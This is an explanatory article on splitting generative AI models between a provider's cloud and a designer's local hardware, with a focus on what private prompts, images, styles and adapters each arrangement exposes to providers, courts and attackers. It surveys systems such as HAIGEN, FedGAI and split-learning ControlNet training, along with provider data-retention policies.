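# Split deployment of generative models: cloud base models, local personal fine-tuning, and what stays private

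## The designer, the provider and what each wants to keep private

Split deployment runs a generative AI model partly in a company's data centre and partly on a computer that the user controls. It suits people who want to use a large image or text model but would rather not hand over their drawings, photographs or writing. The designer is the person or studio with the private material and the local hardware. Most research papers call the designer the "client". The provider is the company that runs the base model, which is the large pretrained model before anyone has tuned it to personal work. The provider's machine is the server.

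Even if the designer's files never leave the designer's machine, a split system still sends some data to the server. If the provider can reconstruct the picture from that data, keeping the file local does little to protect the designer's privacy.

### What there is to protect

In *BLK-Assist*, Grimes and Harrison (2026) describe the kind of case these systems are meant for. They tuned an image model for one artist, Adam Dryden, on 75 full images and 25 detail shots from his archive. They used a custom-built workstation with four graphics cards rather than the cloud because, in their view, privacy is often "a core operational requirement" for personal artistic projects.

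The designer wants to protect an archive of finished pictures, sketches, unreleased work, and commissions under a confidentiality agreement. Text prompts are also sensitive, because a request for a campaign image can reveal a product months before its launch. Outputs are sensitive too, since the designer discards many of them and never meant anyone to see them.

Style is harder to pin down because no single file holds it until someone tunes a model. Tuning usually produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) added to an unchanged base model. Anyone with the adapter and the right base model can then use that style. The adapter also reflects some of the designer's judgement. In *PEFT Strategies for Human–AI Co-Creation in Architectural Morphogenesis*, Fuyuki, Nagao and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of making one image model draw buildings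 patterned after tafoni, a pitted, weathered rock. A tool that copies features from a reference picture scored best on all four of their measures, but at the strength tested, it added the pattern to buildings even when the prompt did not mention it. An adapter trained on tafoni textures followed the prompt more closely. They call the choice of training images a design act. They measured pictures but did not observe designers at work, so their conclusion about control is an inference.

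The provider's main asset in this exchange is the base model's weights. A company that sells access to a model loses its business if customers can copy it, so a provider may refuse to send the designer the whole model, even though that would be the simplest way to protect the designer's privacy.

### How the models work

Most image generators are diffusion models. *Hollowed Net for On-Device Personalization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Cho, Choi and colleagues, describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open example. An autoencoder compresses a picture x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z, and can turn z back into a close copy of x. A text encoder turns the prompt into another array of numbers. The third part, a large network, generates the image.

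Training that network starts with a picture's latent and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

The step number t sets the two coefficients, which determine how much of the picture survives. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes part of it. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

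Two features of this process affect privacy. First, a latent is compressed but not encrypted, so anyone with the decoder can view the picture. Second, generation takes many passes through the same network. NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes these passes as a cause of delay that developers of design tools have to allow for. Published timings for that model use 50 steps for the base version and 16 for a faster one. If a system splits the network between two machines, they must exchange messages at every step, and the server may receive 50 related views of one composition.

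Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table assigns each token a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings go through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result, called an activation, to the next. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. A designer and a provider can split such a model at a chosen cut layer, with the layers before it on one machine and those after it on the other.

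The two families overlap. The text encoder of an image model can be a language model. FLUX.2, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, uses one named Mistral Small, according to a guide from the University of Virginia. Some image generators also work without diffusion. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from November 2026 that builds pictures token by token.

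### Tuning a model on a few pictures

The commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction from two thin matrices:

y = Wx + BAx

Suppose W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, with 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4096 and B is 4096 by 16. A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together A and B have 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as W, and training changes only these. The designer's software repeats this for each matrix it adapts. After training, it can add the product BA into W and run the tuned model with no more computation than the original needs. It can also keep W and BA separate, so that one machine computes Wx, another computes BAx, and either one adds the results.

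The rank limits how much an adapter can hold. In a guide to tuning a small FLUX.2 model, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a rank of 16 by default and 32 for complex or abstract concepts. Grimes and Harrison used 32 for Dryden's sketches. On a standard set of subjects, Cho and colleagues got a likeness score of 0.516 with rank 1 and 0.658 with rank 128, close to the 0.663 they got by tuning every weight.

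LoRA determines which weights change, and *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes what to train them on when the designer has only three to five pictures of a subject. Every picture gets the same caption, made of a rare string of characters followed by an ordinary class word, as in "a [V] dog". The rare string has almost no prior meaning to the model, so training can attach it to this particular dog, while the class word lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs.

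Training on so few pictures makes the model gradually lose the ability to generate any other dog, an effect Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. To counter it, they first use the untuned model to generate about a thousand pictures of generic dogs. The training loss then combines the error on the designer's pictures with the error on the generic ones. With the two weighted equally, about 1,000 training steps were enough, or five minutes on a data-centre graphics card. In a comparison by human raters, 68% found the DreamBooth pictures truer to the subject, against 22% for textual inversion, a method that learns a new embedding without changing the model's weights.

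Ruiz and colleagues tuned the whole network, but current practice often uses their caption format to train a LoRA adapter instead. NVIDIA's *Train a concept LoRA on FLUX.2 Klein with AI Toolkit* suggests five to ten images per concept, and its sample captions pair an invented word with a class word, as in "tjtoy toy". The invented word reveals little in a prompt, but the other words may reveal a good deal.

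### Sending everything to a vendor

The simplest alternative to a split is to upload the pictures. Adobe sells this as Firefly Custom Models, and eWeek's *Adobe Firefly Expands Image and Video Generation With Custom AI Models* (2026) reported that it opened a test version to a wider public in March 2026. Customers upload 10 to 30 images in a consistent style, and Adobe trains, hosts and runs the resulting model. Adobe promises to use the images only for that customer's model and never to train its general models.

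According to a security fact sheet from Adobe (2025), the storage service in the version for large organisations scans uploaded images for viruses, encrypts them with a key that the customer manages and stores them in a data centre in Virginia, Ireland or Japan. The training service then uses the images to produce "delta weights", or changes to the base model, and Adobe stores these alongside the images. A second, encrypted copy stays in a cache until it has gone unused for 14 days. Adobe may also keep prompt text, settings and, after certain user actions, the generated pictures.

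This kind of encryption protects the pictures from thieves and other customers, but not from the provider, whose training software has to read them. For protection against the provider, the designer relies on a contract. Bria's *Tailored Generation* service works similarly, training on 5 to 200 images in about an hour, though customers can also run and tune Bria's models themselves.

Some vendors let designers combine local training with cloud generation. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a designer can train a LoRA adapter at home, then upload it for the company's servers to generate with. The training images stay private in that the designer never uploads them, but the provider holds the adapter and receives every prompt.

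### Keeping everything at home

The alternative is to download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and do everything locally. By late 2026 there are good options. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), released in October, has 5.6 billion parameters and includes a base version intended for tuning. Its most compact builds can generate pictures on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September, has 7 billion parameters and also runs on consumer cards, but commercial users need a separate licence, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1...* (2026). Faisal notes that Nvidia's token-by-token model is open for research only.

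Tuning needs more memory than generating. Even when only a small adapter changes, the training program must pass gradients, which it uses to calculate each correction, back through the large frozen network. Cho and colleagues measured memory use on a Stable Diffusion network of 866 million parameters. Tuning every weight took 16.62 GB, LoRA took 5.23 GB, and their own method, which removes the middle layers during training and restores them afterwards, took 3.88 GB. Generating a picture took about 3.5 GB.

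Current models need more memory, but still an amount a studio can provide. Black Forest Labs gives a minimum of 12 GB of graphics memory for the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 Klein and 22 GB for the 9-billion version, with training times of one to three hours. FLUX 3 Image Klein is between them in size and probably in memory use. Higher resolutions may need more than these minimums. AWS advises staying at 512 by 512 pixels even with 24 GB, whereas Black Forest Labs recommends at least 1024 for final training. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision greatly reduces memory use. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025) shows how to tune a 12-billion-parameter model in under about 10 GB. Phones could tune small models as early as 2023, when the app maker Draw Things did so on an iPhone 15 Pro in about 6 GB, at an hour per 500 steps.

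Quality is the stronger argument for involving a provider. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. In a version whose newest entries are from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195, and the best open-weight model, Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1035. On the usual Elo formula, that 160-point gap means voters would prefer the closed model about 72% of the time. The versions of FLUX.2 Klein that designers tune scored far lower, at 902 and 793.

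FLUX 3 Image Klein was released too late for that ranking. In its maker's own tests, it scored higher than Qwen-Image-2.1 and 91 points above the standard 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein. If that gain carried over to the ranking, it would score about 1030, which would not narrow the gap at the top. But a general leaderboard does not measure how well a model draws in a particular designer's style, and a weaker model tuned on a designer's archive may serve that designer better than a stronger one that was not trained on it.

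A designer who has a 24 GB card and a suitable licence, and who gets satisfactory results from an open model, has little reason to split the model. Splitting is worth the added complexity when the designer wants a closed model or one too large for their hardware. With a closed model, the provider must also cooperate, because only the provider can build the server's half.

### Who might be looking

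How well a split protects private data depends on what the other side is prepared to do. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed protocol but keeps whatever it receives and tries to extract private information from it. This covers both a provider that mines its logs and a thief who later steals them. Either would mainly use a reconstruction attack, which recovers an input picture or text from the numbers the designer's machine sent.

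A malicious server breaks the protocol. It might alter the weights it uses or supplies so that the designer's replies reveal more information than they should. A defence that works against a curious server can fail against a malicious one, and the designer may have no way to notice. Trusted hardware is one attempt to remove the need to trust the machine's operator. It is a sealed area of a chip that the operator is not supposed to be able to read.

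The third adversary is an outsider who obtains the adapter without access to the traffic. This is plausible because adapters are small files, typically 10 to 200 MB, and Black Forest Labs lists ease of sharing among their advantages. With the matching base model, the outsider can imitate the style immediately. The outsider can also use a membership inference attack to try to determine whether a given picture was in the training set, which could expose an unreleased commission.

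The four main kinds of split send different things over the network, so they expose different things to these adversaries. In the first kind, the cloud and the studio run separate models, as in HAIGEN, a system for fashion designers. The table lists the four kinds between the two unsplit baselines.

| Arrangement | Designer sends | Provider sends |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the cloud | Training images and prompts | Finished images |
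| Separate models in cloud and studio | Prompts | Finished images, which local models rework |
| One model divided at a cut layer | Activations; in training, often gradients too | Activations or gradients from the other part |
| Only the adapter on the device | The adapter's results for each adapted layer | The inputs to those layers |
| Tuning on a compressed copy of the base model | The finished adapter, if the full model is to use it | The compressed copy, once |
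| Everything on local hardware | Nothing | The full base weights, once |

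## Systems that give the cloud and the studio separate models

The simplest way to split the work is to leave each model whole and choose which machine runs it. A large cloud model does the parts of a job that need no private files, and smaller models in the studio do the rest. *HAIGEN* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a system of this kind for fashion designers. One cloud model makes reference pictures from text, and three local models make sketches, recommend sketches and colour them. Jiang and colleagues say this protects the designer's privacy because personal data never has to leave the studio. That is largely true of the sketches, but much less true of the ideas behind them, because the designer's text goes to the cloud model.

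### One coat, from prompt to coloured sketch

In *HAIGEN*, a designer gives a text prompt to a cloud model, an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One test prompt asks for a girl in a khaki coat with her hands in her pockets. The model returns matching pictures, and the designer can reword the prompt to change the setting, colour or style, then download the picture closest to their idea. The model has LoRA adapters for different styles and also uses ControlNet, an add-on network that makes the output follow a second input, such as an outline or a pose.

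Meanwhile, the studio builds a library of sketches. Jiang and colleagues collected many clothing photographs from the web, and a local network redraws them in the designer's style. This network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes drawings and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. The finished network takes up less than 14 MB. It trained in about two and a half minutes on one data-centre graphics card and can redraw 135 pictures a second.

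The designer gives the downloaded picture of the coat to the local recommender. This program turns the picture and every sketch in the library into lists of numbers, then scores each pair by cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The recommender shows the highest-scoring sketches. The designer picks one and redraws whatever needs changing, such as the collar or pockets.

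A local diffusion model then colours the refined sketch. At every step, it receives the sketch alongside the noisy image, which keeps the colour within the designer's lines. It also receives a summary of the cloud picture's style, which supplies the palette. Jiang and colleagues scored the results by FID, a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better, and their model scored 18.1, compared with 30.7 for the best of the five earlier methods they tested.

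### A style stored as averages

The sketch network's way of storing a style affects what a thief could do with it. The network starts with VGG-16, an older image-recognition model that turns a picture into a stack of maps called channels. Each channel records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each point in the picture. Before training, the program runs all the designer's sketches through VGG-16 and calculates a mean μ_s and a standard deviation σ_s (the square root of the variance) for each channel. It then adjusts the features x of each library photograph to match:

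APSN(x, μ_s, σ_s) = σ_s × (x − μ(x)) / (σ(x) + 0.000001) + μ_s

APSN stands for adaptive personalized style normalization. The fraction removes the photograph's mean and standard deviation, and the rest of the formula substitutes the designer's. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, but 5 and 0.5 in the designer's sketches. A point with the value 4 becomes 0.5 × (4 − 2) / 1 + 5, or 6. The point is still two standard deviations above the mean, but on the designer's scale. The decoder, the last part of the network, then turns the adjusted features into a drawing.

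Jiang and colleagues do this at four depths of VGG-16, which in the standard version have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. The stored style is therefore 960 means and 960 standard deviations, or less than 8 kB, whether the designer supplied ten sketches or a thousand. Omitting this step clearly worsened quality, raising the FID for one professional designer's sketches from 77.0 to 98.2.

The program averages over every position in every sketch, so the 1,920 numbers don't record where any line was. Nobody could recover a particular collar from them, although averages over very few sketches would describe those few fairly closely. The style is easier to steal. Someone who copied the numbers and the trained decoder could redraw any garment in roughly the designer's style without the original sketches, so deleting the sketches would not protect it. The decoder may also hold more detail than the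 averages, because it learned from the same drawings. HAIGEN keeps the averages and the decoder in the studio, so the provider gets neither.

### What designers told the researchers

Before building the system, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 51 people in fashion design with a 17-question online form. Of these, 45 (88.24%) worried about their design concepts leaking, and 46 (90.2%) worried about the privacy of their finished works.

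Only 12 of the 51 respondents were professional designers. Students were the largest group, and two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. Many respondents had probably never handled a confidential commission, so the survey is weak evidence about working studios. The published questions also don't separate fear of the provider from fear of rivals or the public.

Forty-nine of the same people preferred text-to-image AI for finding inspiration. At least 43 must therefore have worried about leaked concepts and also wanted a tool that creates this risk by having them type their concepts in.

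### What still reaches the provider

Jiang and colleagues compare HAIGEN with other systems in a table. They report that 72% of its computation runs in the cloud and 28% in the studio, but don't explain how they measured the shares. They mark "upload from local" as absent for HAIGEN but present for the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E, and for DataMix, an earlier system that also divides work between a device and the cloud. In the accompanying text, they claim only that designers upload no private data related to images, which is accurate as long as the designer sends only text.

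A prompt can reveal a design concept. Jiang and colleagues say that generating inspiration images raises no privacy concerns, yet they criticize Midjourney and DALL-E for requiring designers to upload their private works and inspirations. A designer who describes an unreleased coat to HAIGEN's cloud model is also uploading a private inspiration.

The table also contrasts Midjourney's public display of pictures with HAIGEN's results, which stay with the designer or on the studio's own network. This difference affects what other users can see more than what the provider can see. According to Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private*, pictures are public by default, but customers on the Pro and Mega plans can use "Stealth mode" to hide them from other users of the website. Midjourney still makes the pictures on its own servers.

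HAIGEN's provider likewise has every picture its model makes. The local steps then make the design more like one of those pictures, because the recommender searches for sketches that resemble it and the colouring model uses its palette. The provider could therefore have a rough preview of the finished coat without receiving the sketch. How closely the picture resembles the coat depends on how much the designer redraws, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure this.

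Personalising the cloud model would expose more. The researchers' experiments used an open collection of 3,100 clothing images, so they put no one's private work at risk. But the researchers promise that designers can personalise every model in the system. A studio that wanted cloud pictures in its house style would have to upload either training images or a finished adapter. ControlNet creates a similar problem, because the machine that runs it needs the control image. A designer who used a rough sketch to fix the coat's silhouette would be uploading the kind of file that HAIGEN is supposed to keep local. The next section covers a method some researchers have tried for hiding prompts from the server while training a ControlNet.

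Jiang and colleagues measured picture quality, speed and users' opinions but did not test privacy with any attack, so their privacy claim depends on the system's layout. The layout supports this claim well for the sketches, since a provider can't reconstruct a file from messages that contain nothing derived from it. But the provider can learn the concept without an attack, because the prompt arrives as readable text.

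The cloud stage also saves designers a lot of time. In a trial with six graduate students, the three using HAIGEN took about half an hour to find references, while the three using their usual methods took about four hours. A studio could keep most of that benefit by running the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, itself. The model is small by current standards and, judging by Cho and colleagues' measurements, needs little memory to generate pictures. HAIGEN's design makes more sense with a cloud model that the studio can't run, and in that case the provider's records matter a great deal.

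### A week in the provider's log

A studio might spend five days on an unreleased collection of coats, commissioned by a ferry company under a confidentiality agreement. If it sends the provider 40 prompts a day and gets four pictures for each, the provider could have 200 prompts and 800 pictures by Friday evening. The prompts below are invented, but they follow the way a designer would narrow down an idea.

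| Day | Typical prompt | What a reader of the log could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Work coats in the style of 1950s harbour crews, waxed cotton | Type of garment, historical source and fabric |
| Tuesday | Khaki waxed coat with a storm collar and large patch pockets | The leading design |
| Wednesday | The same coat in rust, then navy, then without a hood | The colour range and the options under consideration |
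| Thursday | The same coat on ferry staff, with a wave logo on the left sleeve | The likely client |
| Friday | Advertising photograph of the coat on a car deck in early spring | The launch season and the campaign |

The provider can also connect these requests to a customer. Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists usernames, text and image prompts, IP addresses, usage data and organisational details such as a job title among the information the company may collect. If the log includes times, the provider can see how the idea developed. It can infer which designs survived from the prompts the designer kept revising, and what the client probably rejected from the ones the designer abandoned.

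The log would not contain the studio's sketches, its sketch library, the style averages, the redrawn collar or the final coloured sheet. A competitor who obtained the log couldn't use it to reproduce the designer's drawing style, but could release a similar coat first.

The designer can reveal less to the cloud by writing vaguer prompts. HAIGEN's local models accept any reference picture, so the designer could ask the cloud for an ordinary khaki work coat and add the client's name, the logo and the unusual pockets locally. The reference pictures would then match the idea less closely. In interviews after the trial, the designers praised the system for letting them get the pictures they wanted from detailed descriptions, so vaguer prompts would sacrifice part of what they liked.

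### How long providers keep the records

Retention periods vary by provider and by type of account. In its developer documentation from late 2026, OpenAI says it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts and responses, and the same period applies to image generation and editing. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people. It keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them. It does not train its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in.

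Business customers can apply for "zero data retention", which removes their content from the abuse logs. The option covers GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, the model that led the image ranking described earlier. But OpenAI must approve each customer, and a small studio can't count on approval. Even for approved customers, OpenAI confirms in a statement on the policy that it keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. A reviewer would therefore see a designer's private picture if the scanner flagged it by mistake.

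Data retention terms can also depend on the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. These terms matter to a designer who uses a language model to write a brief or refine a prompt before generating pictures.

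Midjourney sets no fixed retention period for personal data. It promises to keep the data only as long as its stated purposes require, which include improving the service and resolving disputes. It may also transfer the data to another company in a merger or bankruptcy.

Courts can override a provider's schedule for deleting data. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The copyright case was about the use of The New York Times' articles to train language models. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and developers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers.

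OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The company said the next month that it would still store some data from April to September, with access limited to a small legal and security team. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the revised order also requires OpenAI to keep data on accounts that the newspaper has flagged. A designer who deleted a conversation in June 2025 would normally have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI may have kept it much longer.

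The dispute over those logs was continuing in July 2026, when Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the Times and other news organisations had asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. The risk of such accusations gives providers a reason to delete less.

Stored records can also end up with another company in the same creative industry. On December 1, 2026, a federal judge gave Udio, which runs an AI music generator, until December 18 to hand Sony Music a sample of its records of users' prompts and the resulting tracks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The two companies had hired a neutral statistician to help choose a representative sample. Neither the order nor their letter to the court specifies whose prompts the sample will include, or whether names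 will accompany them. Udio's customers had no say in whether it would be sued, and a fashion designer using a cloud image model has similarly little say in whether the model's provider is sued.

### FedGAI and the exchange of weights

Some of the same researchers at Hunan University later built a system that uses the cloud for something else. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGAI*, wanted designers to be able to borrow from each other's styles without showing each other their sketches. They used federated learning, in which participants train copies of the same model on their own data and send the weights, rather than the data, to a central server. In the simplest version, the server averages the weights from K participants:

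w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K

In FedGAI, each designer has a small GAN that turns colour pictures of clothes into sketches. Like HAIGEN's, it stores means and standard deviations calculated from the designer's drawings. The designers upload only the discriminator, which has about 1.5 million of the model's roughly 10 million parameters. Wu and colleagues chose this to save time on the network. FedGAI averages the uploaded discriminators and returns the result to all the designers, who train again from there. In the main tests, each GAN made 11 passes through its designer's data between exchanges, and there were 11 exchanges.

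The discriminator doesn't draw, but it can carry a designer's style because it has learned to recognise what that designer's sketches look like. It evaluates sketches using Gram matrices, which are tables showing which visual features tend to occur together. When the server returns a blended discriminator, the local generator trains against it, which probably pushes the drawings towards a mixture of styles.

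Designers can also choose whose style to borrow. If several people want to work with Designer A's style, A uploads weights to the server, which passes them on. The others combine these with their own models and repeat the exchange until they like the result. Wu and colleagues refer only to A's "GAN parameters", so it is unclear whether these include the generator. If they do, the recipients can draw in A's style without first combining models.

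Eight fashion students each drew about 200 sketches for the tests. Wu and colleagues found that FedGAI produced better blended sketches than three standard federated learning methods and converged sooner. It scored best when only two designers took part. Like the HAIGEN tests, these measured quality and speed but did not include a privacy attack.

FedGAI removes HAIGEN's most obvious leak, since designers don't describe their ideas to a cloud model. The colour picture of an unreleased coat and the sketch made from it both stay on the designer's machine. But FedGAI shares the designer's style, which HAIGEN keeps private. The weights carry that style, and the system is meant to let other people draw with it. Wu and colleagues present this as protection for intellectual property and write that federated learning eliminates privacy leakage between collaborators. It does keep the original files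 private, but it cannot hide the style from the people who receive it.

Designers therefore have to trust one another as well as whoever runs the server. Someone who leaves the group can't take back weights that others have already copied. Averaging doesn't hide a designer's contribution from the server, which receives each set of weights before combining them. When the group borrows from only one person, the recipients get that person's weights unaveraged. The section on fine-tuned weights discusses whether someone could recover individual sketches from such weights.

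These risks are easier to accept within one studio, where the designers may already share a house style. The studio also wouldn't need an outside provider. The server Wu and colleagues used had 2 GB of memory and a 1-megabit connection, so an old office computer could probably do the averaging.

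## Dividing one model between the device and the cloud

In HAIGEN and FedGAI, every machine runs a complete model. A designer and a provider can instead share one model, with a few layers running in the studio and the rest on the server. The designer can then use, or even tune, a model too large for the studio's hardware, and doesn't have to send out prompts or pictures in readable form. But the server does receive activations calculated directly from the private material, whereas HAIGEN's server receives nothing derived from the designer's sketches. The next section discusses how much an attacker can recover from those activations.

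### What the two machines exchange

In split inference, the two machines run the model but do not train it. The device turns the designer's text or picture into numbers, runs the layers before the cut and sends the resulting activations to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the output. With a language model, the server therefore has the whole reply as text, even though it never received the prompt as text.

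Split learning also trains the model, which requires a label (the correct answer) for each training example. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic form in which the device sends the server the labels along with the activations. The server finishes the calculation, measures the error against the labels and works backwards through its layers to compute the gradients. It returns the gradients for the cut layer, and the device uses them to adjust its own layers.

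Labels can reveal the private material. A language model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the training text shifted by one word. If a designer's note reads "waxed coat with a storm collar", the labels are "coat with a storm collar", and a server that receives them can read almost all of the note without using the activations.

In a diffusion model, the label is the noise ε that the device mixed into the picture's latent z. A server that has both ε and the noisy latent z_t can rearrange the training formula from the first section:

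z = (z_t − σ_t ε) / α_t

Yao's *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for ControlNet* places the cut after the diffusion network's first block. A cut before that block would send z_t itself to the server, which could then recover z and decode it to see the picture.

In the U-shaped form, the device runs the first and last layers of the model, and the server runs only the middle. The labels stay on the device because the device computes the error itself.

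| Message in one training step | Plain form | U-shaped form |
|---|---|---|
| Device to server | Activations and labels | Activations |
| Server to device | Gradients for the device's layers | Activations from the middle layers |
| Device to server | None | Gradients for the middle layers |
| Server to device | None | Gradients for the device's first layers |

This doubles the traffic, according to Liu and colleagues, but it keeps the server from receiving the labels, or the finished output when the designer later uses the model.

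Most of the other variants in their survey are for groups. In sequential split learning, participants take turns training with the server, and each passes their updated layers to the next person. In parallel split learning, they all train at once. Split federated learning adds a server that periodically averages everyone's local layers, much as FedGAI averages discriminators. These variants are unnecessary for a designer working alone. A studio with several designers might need one, but sharing the local layers gives weights tuned on private work to colleagues or the averaging server.

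### Why image models are awkward to cut

Language models are easy to split because each layer passes its results only to the next one. The noise-predicting network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which has a more complicated layout. Four "down" blocks shrink the latent, a middle block processes it, and four "up" blocks enlarge it. Each down block also sends its output directly to the matching up block through a skip connection.

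*Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) explains how skip connections affect what the device must send. If the device runs the first two down blocks, it has to send the outputs of both. The server needs the second block's output to continue and the first block's output for the skip connection to the last up block.

Moving the cut deeper therefore increases both the traffic and the device's workload. With a cut after the first down block, the device trains about 6% of the weights and sends one block's output. With a cut after the second, it trains 17% and sends two outputs, and with a cut after the third, it trains 36% and sends three. If the device also runs the middle block and the first two up blocks, it still sends three outputs and does most of the work meant for the server.

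For older image-recognition networks, researchers often recommended cutting late to protect privacy, since deeper layers retain less of the input. That advice fails for a U-Net because the server gets the early outputs anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend cutting after the first down block.

A U-shaped split can avoid some of this traffic by keeping both ends of a skip connection on the same machine, so that the connection's data does not need to cross the network. *SplitFed resilience to packet loss* (2023) describes a U-Net for analysing embryo images, with the first and last layers on the client's machine and the rest on a server.

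Newer image models may be easier to divide. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, uses a transformer, a stack of similar layers without the U-Net's long links. Yao ran experiments on older U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, as did Wang and colleagues, so their measurements may not apply to the newer models.

### Training without waiting for the server

Yao wanted to let people train a ControlNet on their own pictures. Doing this on one machine takes at least 23.82 GB of graphics memory. Ordinary split learning reduces the device's share to 2.78 GB, so memory is no longer an obstacle, but training is slow because the device and the server keep waiting for each other.

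The delay comes from the condition encoder, the part of a ControlNet that turns the control image into features. It normally starts untrained. If it runs on the device, the server has to return gradients for it at every step, and the device cannot continue until they arrive. Yao replaces it with an encoder that the diffusion model already contains and leaves that encoder's weights unchanged. Nothing on the device then needs training, so the server has no gradients to return and the device can send batches of activations without waiting.

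| | Ordinary split learning | Yao's design |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory | 2.78 GB | 2.75 GB |
| Server memory | 22.04 GB | 22.04 GB |
| Device time | 22.46 hours | 0.45 hours |
| Server time | 14.10 hours | 14.10 hours |
| Data exchanged | 559 GB | 187 GB |

Yao's design also reduces the total time because the machines can work simultaneously. Ordinary split learning takes D + S + N hours, where D, S and N are the hours spent on the device, the server and the network, while Yao's design takes only as long as the largest of the three. On a connection that carries 100 megabits a second in both directions, ordinary split learning takes about 12.4 hours to transfer 559 GB and 49 hours in total. With Yao's design, the transfer takes just over four hours and overlaps with the server's work, so the whole job takes about 14.1 hours. If the studio's upload speed is below about 30 megabits a second,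 the network becomes the bottleneck.

These figures come from training on MS-COCO, a large public collection of photographs. Training on a small archive would probably need fewer steps and send less data.

The effect on image quality depends on the type of control image. Yao's design had better FID scores than ordinary split learning for rough scribbles (13.45 against 19.46) and for maps that mark out regions of a picture (14.35 against 17.74). It scored clearly worse for detailed edge drawings (18.59 against 11.46), which are the closest of the three to a designer's line work. Yao concludes that the full system protects privacy without loss of image quality, but the edge result doesn't support that.

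The device holds only layers that don't change during training, so all the weights trained on the designer's pictures are on the server. The provider therefore ends up with the trained ControlNet, even though it never received the pictures as files.

### Keeping the prompt on the device

In Stable Diffusion, every block of the network normally receives the encoded prompt, so a server that runs most of the blocks needs it. Yao avoids sending the prompt during training by giving it only to the first block, which runs on the device. The server's blocks then have to work without text, and Yao handles this differently in each of its two networks.

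The ControlNet is still being trained and can adapt to changes, so Yao replaces its attention to the text prompt with attention to the control image's features. The main diffusion network is frozen and can't adapt, so Yao keeps its text connections and gives them a single list of 768 zeros in place of the encoded prompt.

Hiding the prompt this way did little harm. FID improved slightly for edge drawings, from 18.59 to 16.80, and worsened slightly for region maps, from 14.35 to 15.68. A score for how well the pictures matched their prompts hardly changed in either case.

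The server no longer receives the prompt in readable form, which protects it better than HAIGEN does. However, the first block's activations still carry some information about the words, because the block has already combined the prompt with the picture. Yao's method also covers only training, so a designer who later sends prompts to the server to generate pictures will reveal them. Yao adds defences based on noise, which a later section examines.

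### Handing over partway through the picture

A layer split makes image generation slow because each step requires a network round trip. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, 50 steps add four seconds of delay, not counting the time to transfer the activations. Several research groups have divided the steps instead. A large model on the server runs the early steps, then sends the half-finished latent to a smaller model on the device, which runs the rest. This requires only one exchange per image.

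This works because the steps do different jobs. The early ones settle the composition and the objects in it, which is where a large model's better grasp of the prompt matters. The later ones mostly add detail. The two models must use the same latent format, and the small one must start from the right amount of noise. If their schedules differ, the device can choose its starting step s′ by finding the noise level closest to the one where the server stopped:

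s′ = the step j that minimises |σ_j(device) − σ_s(server)|

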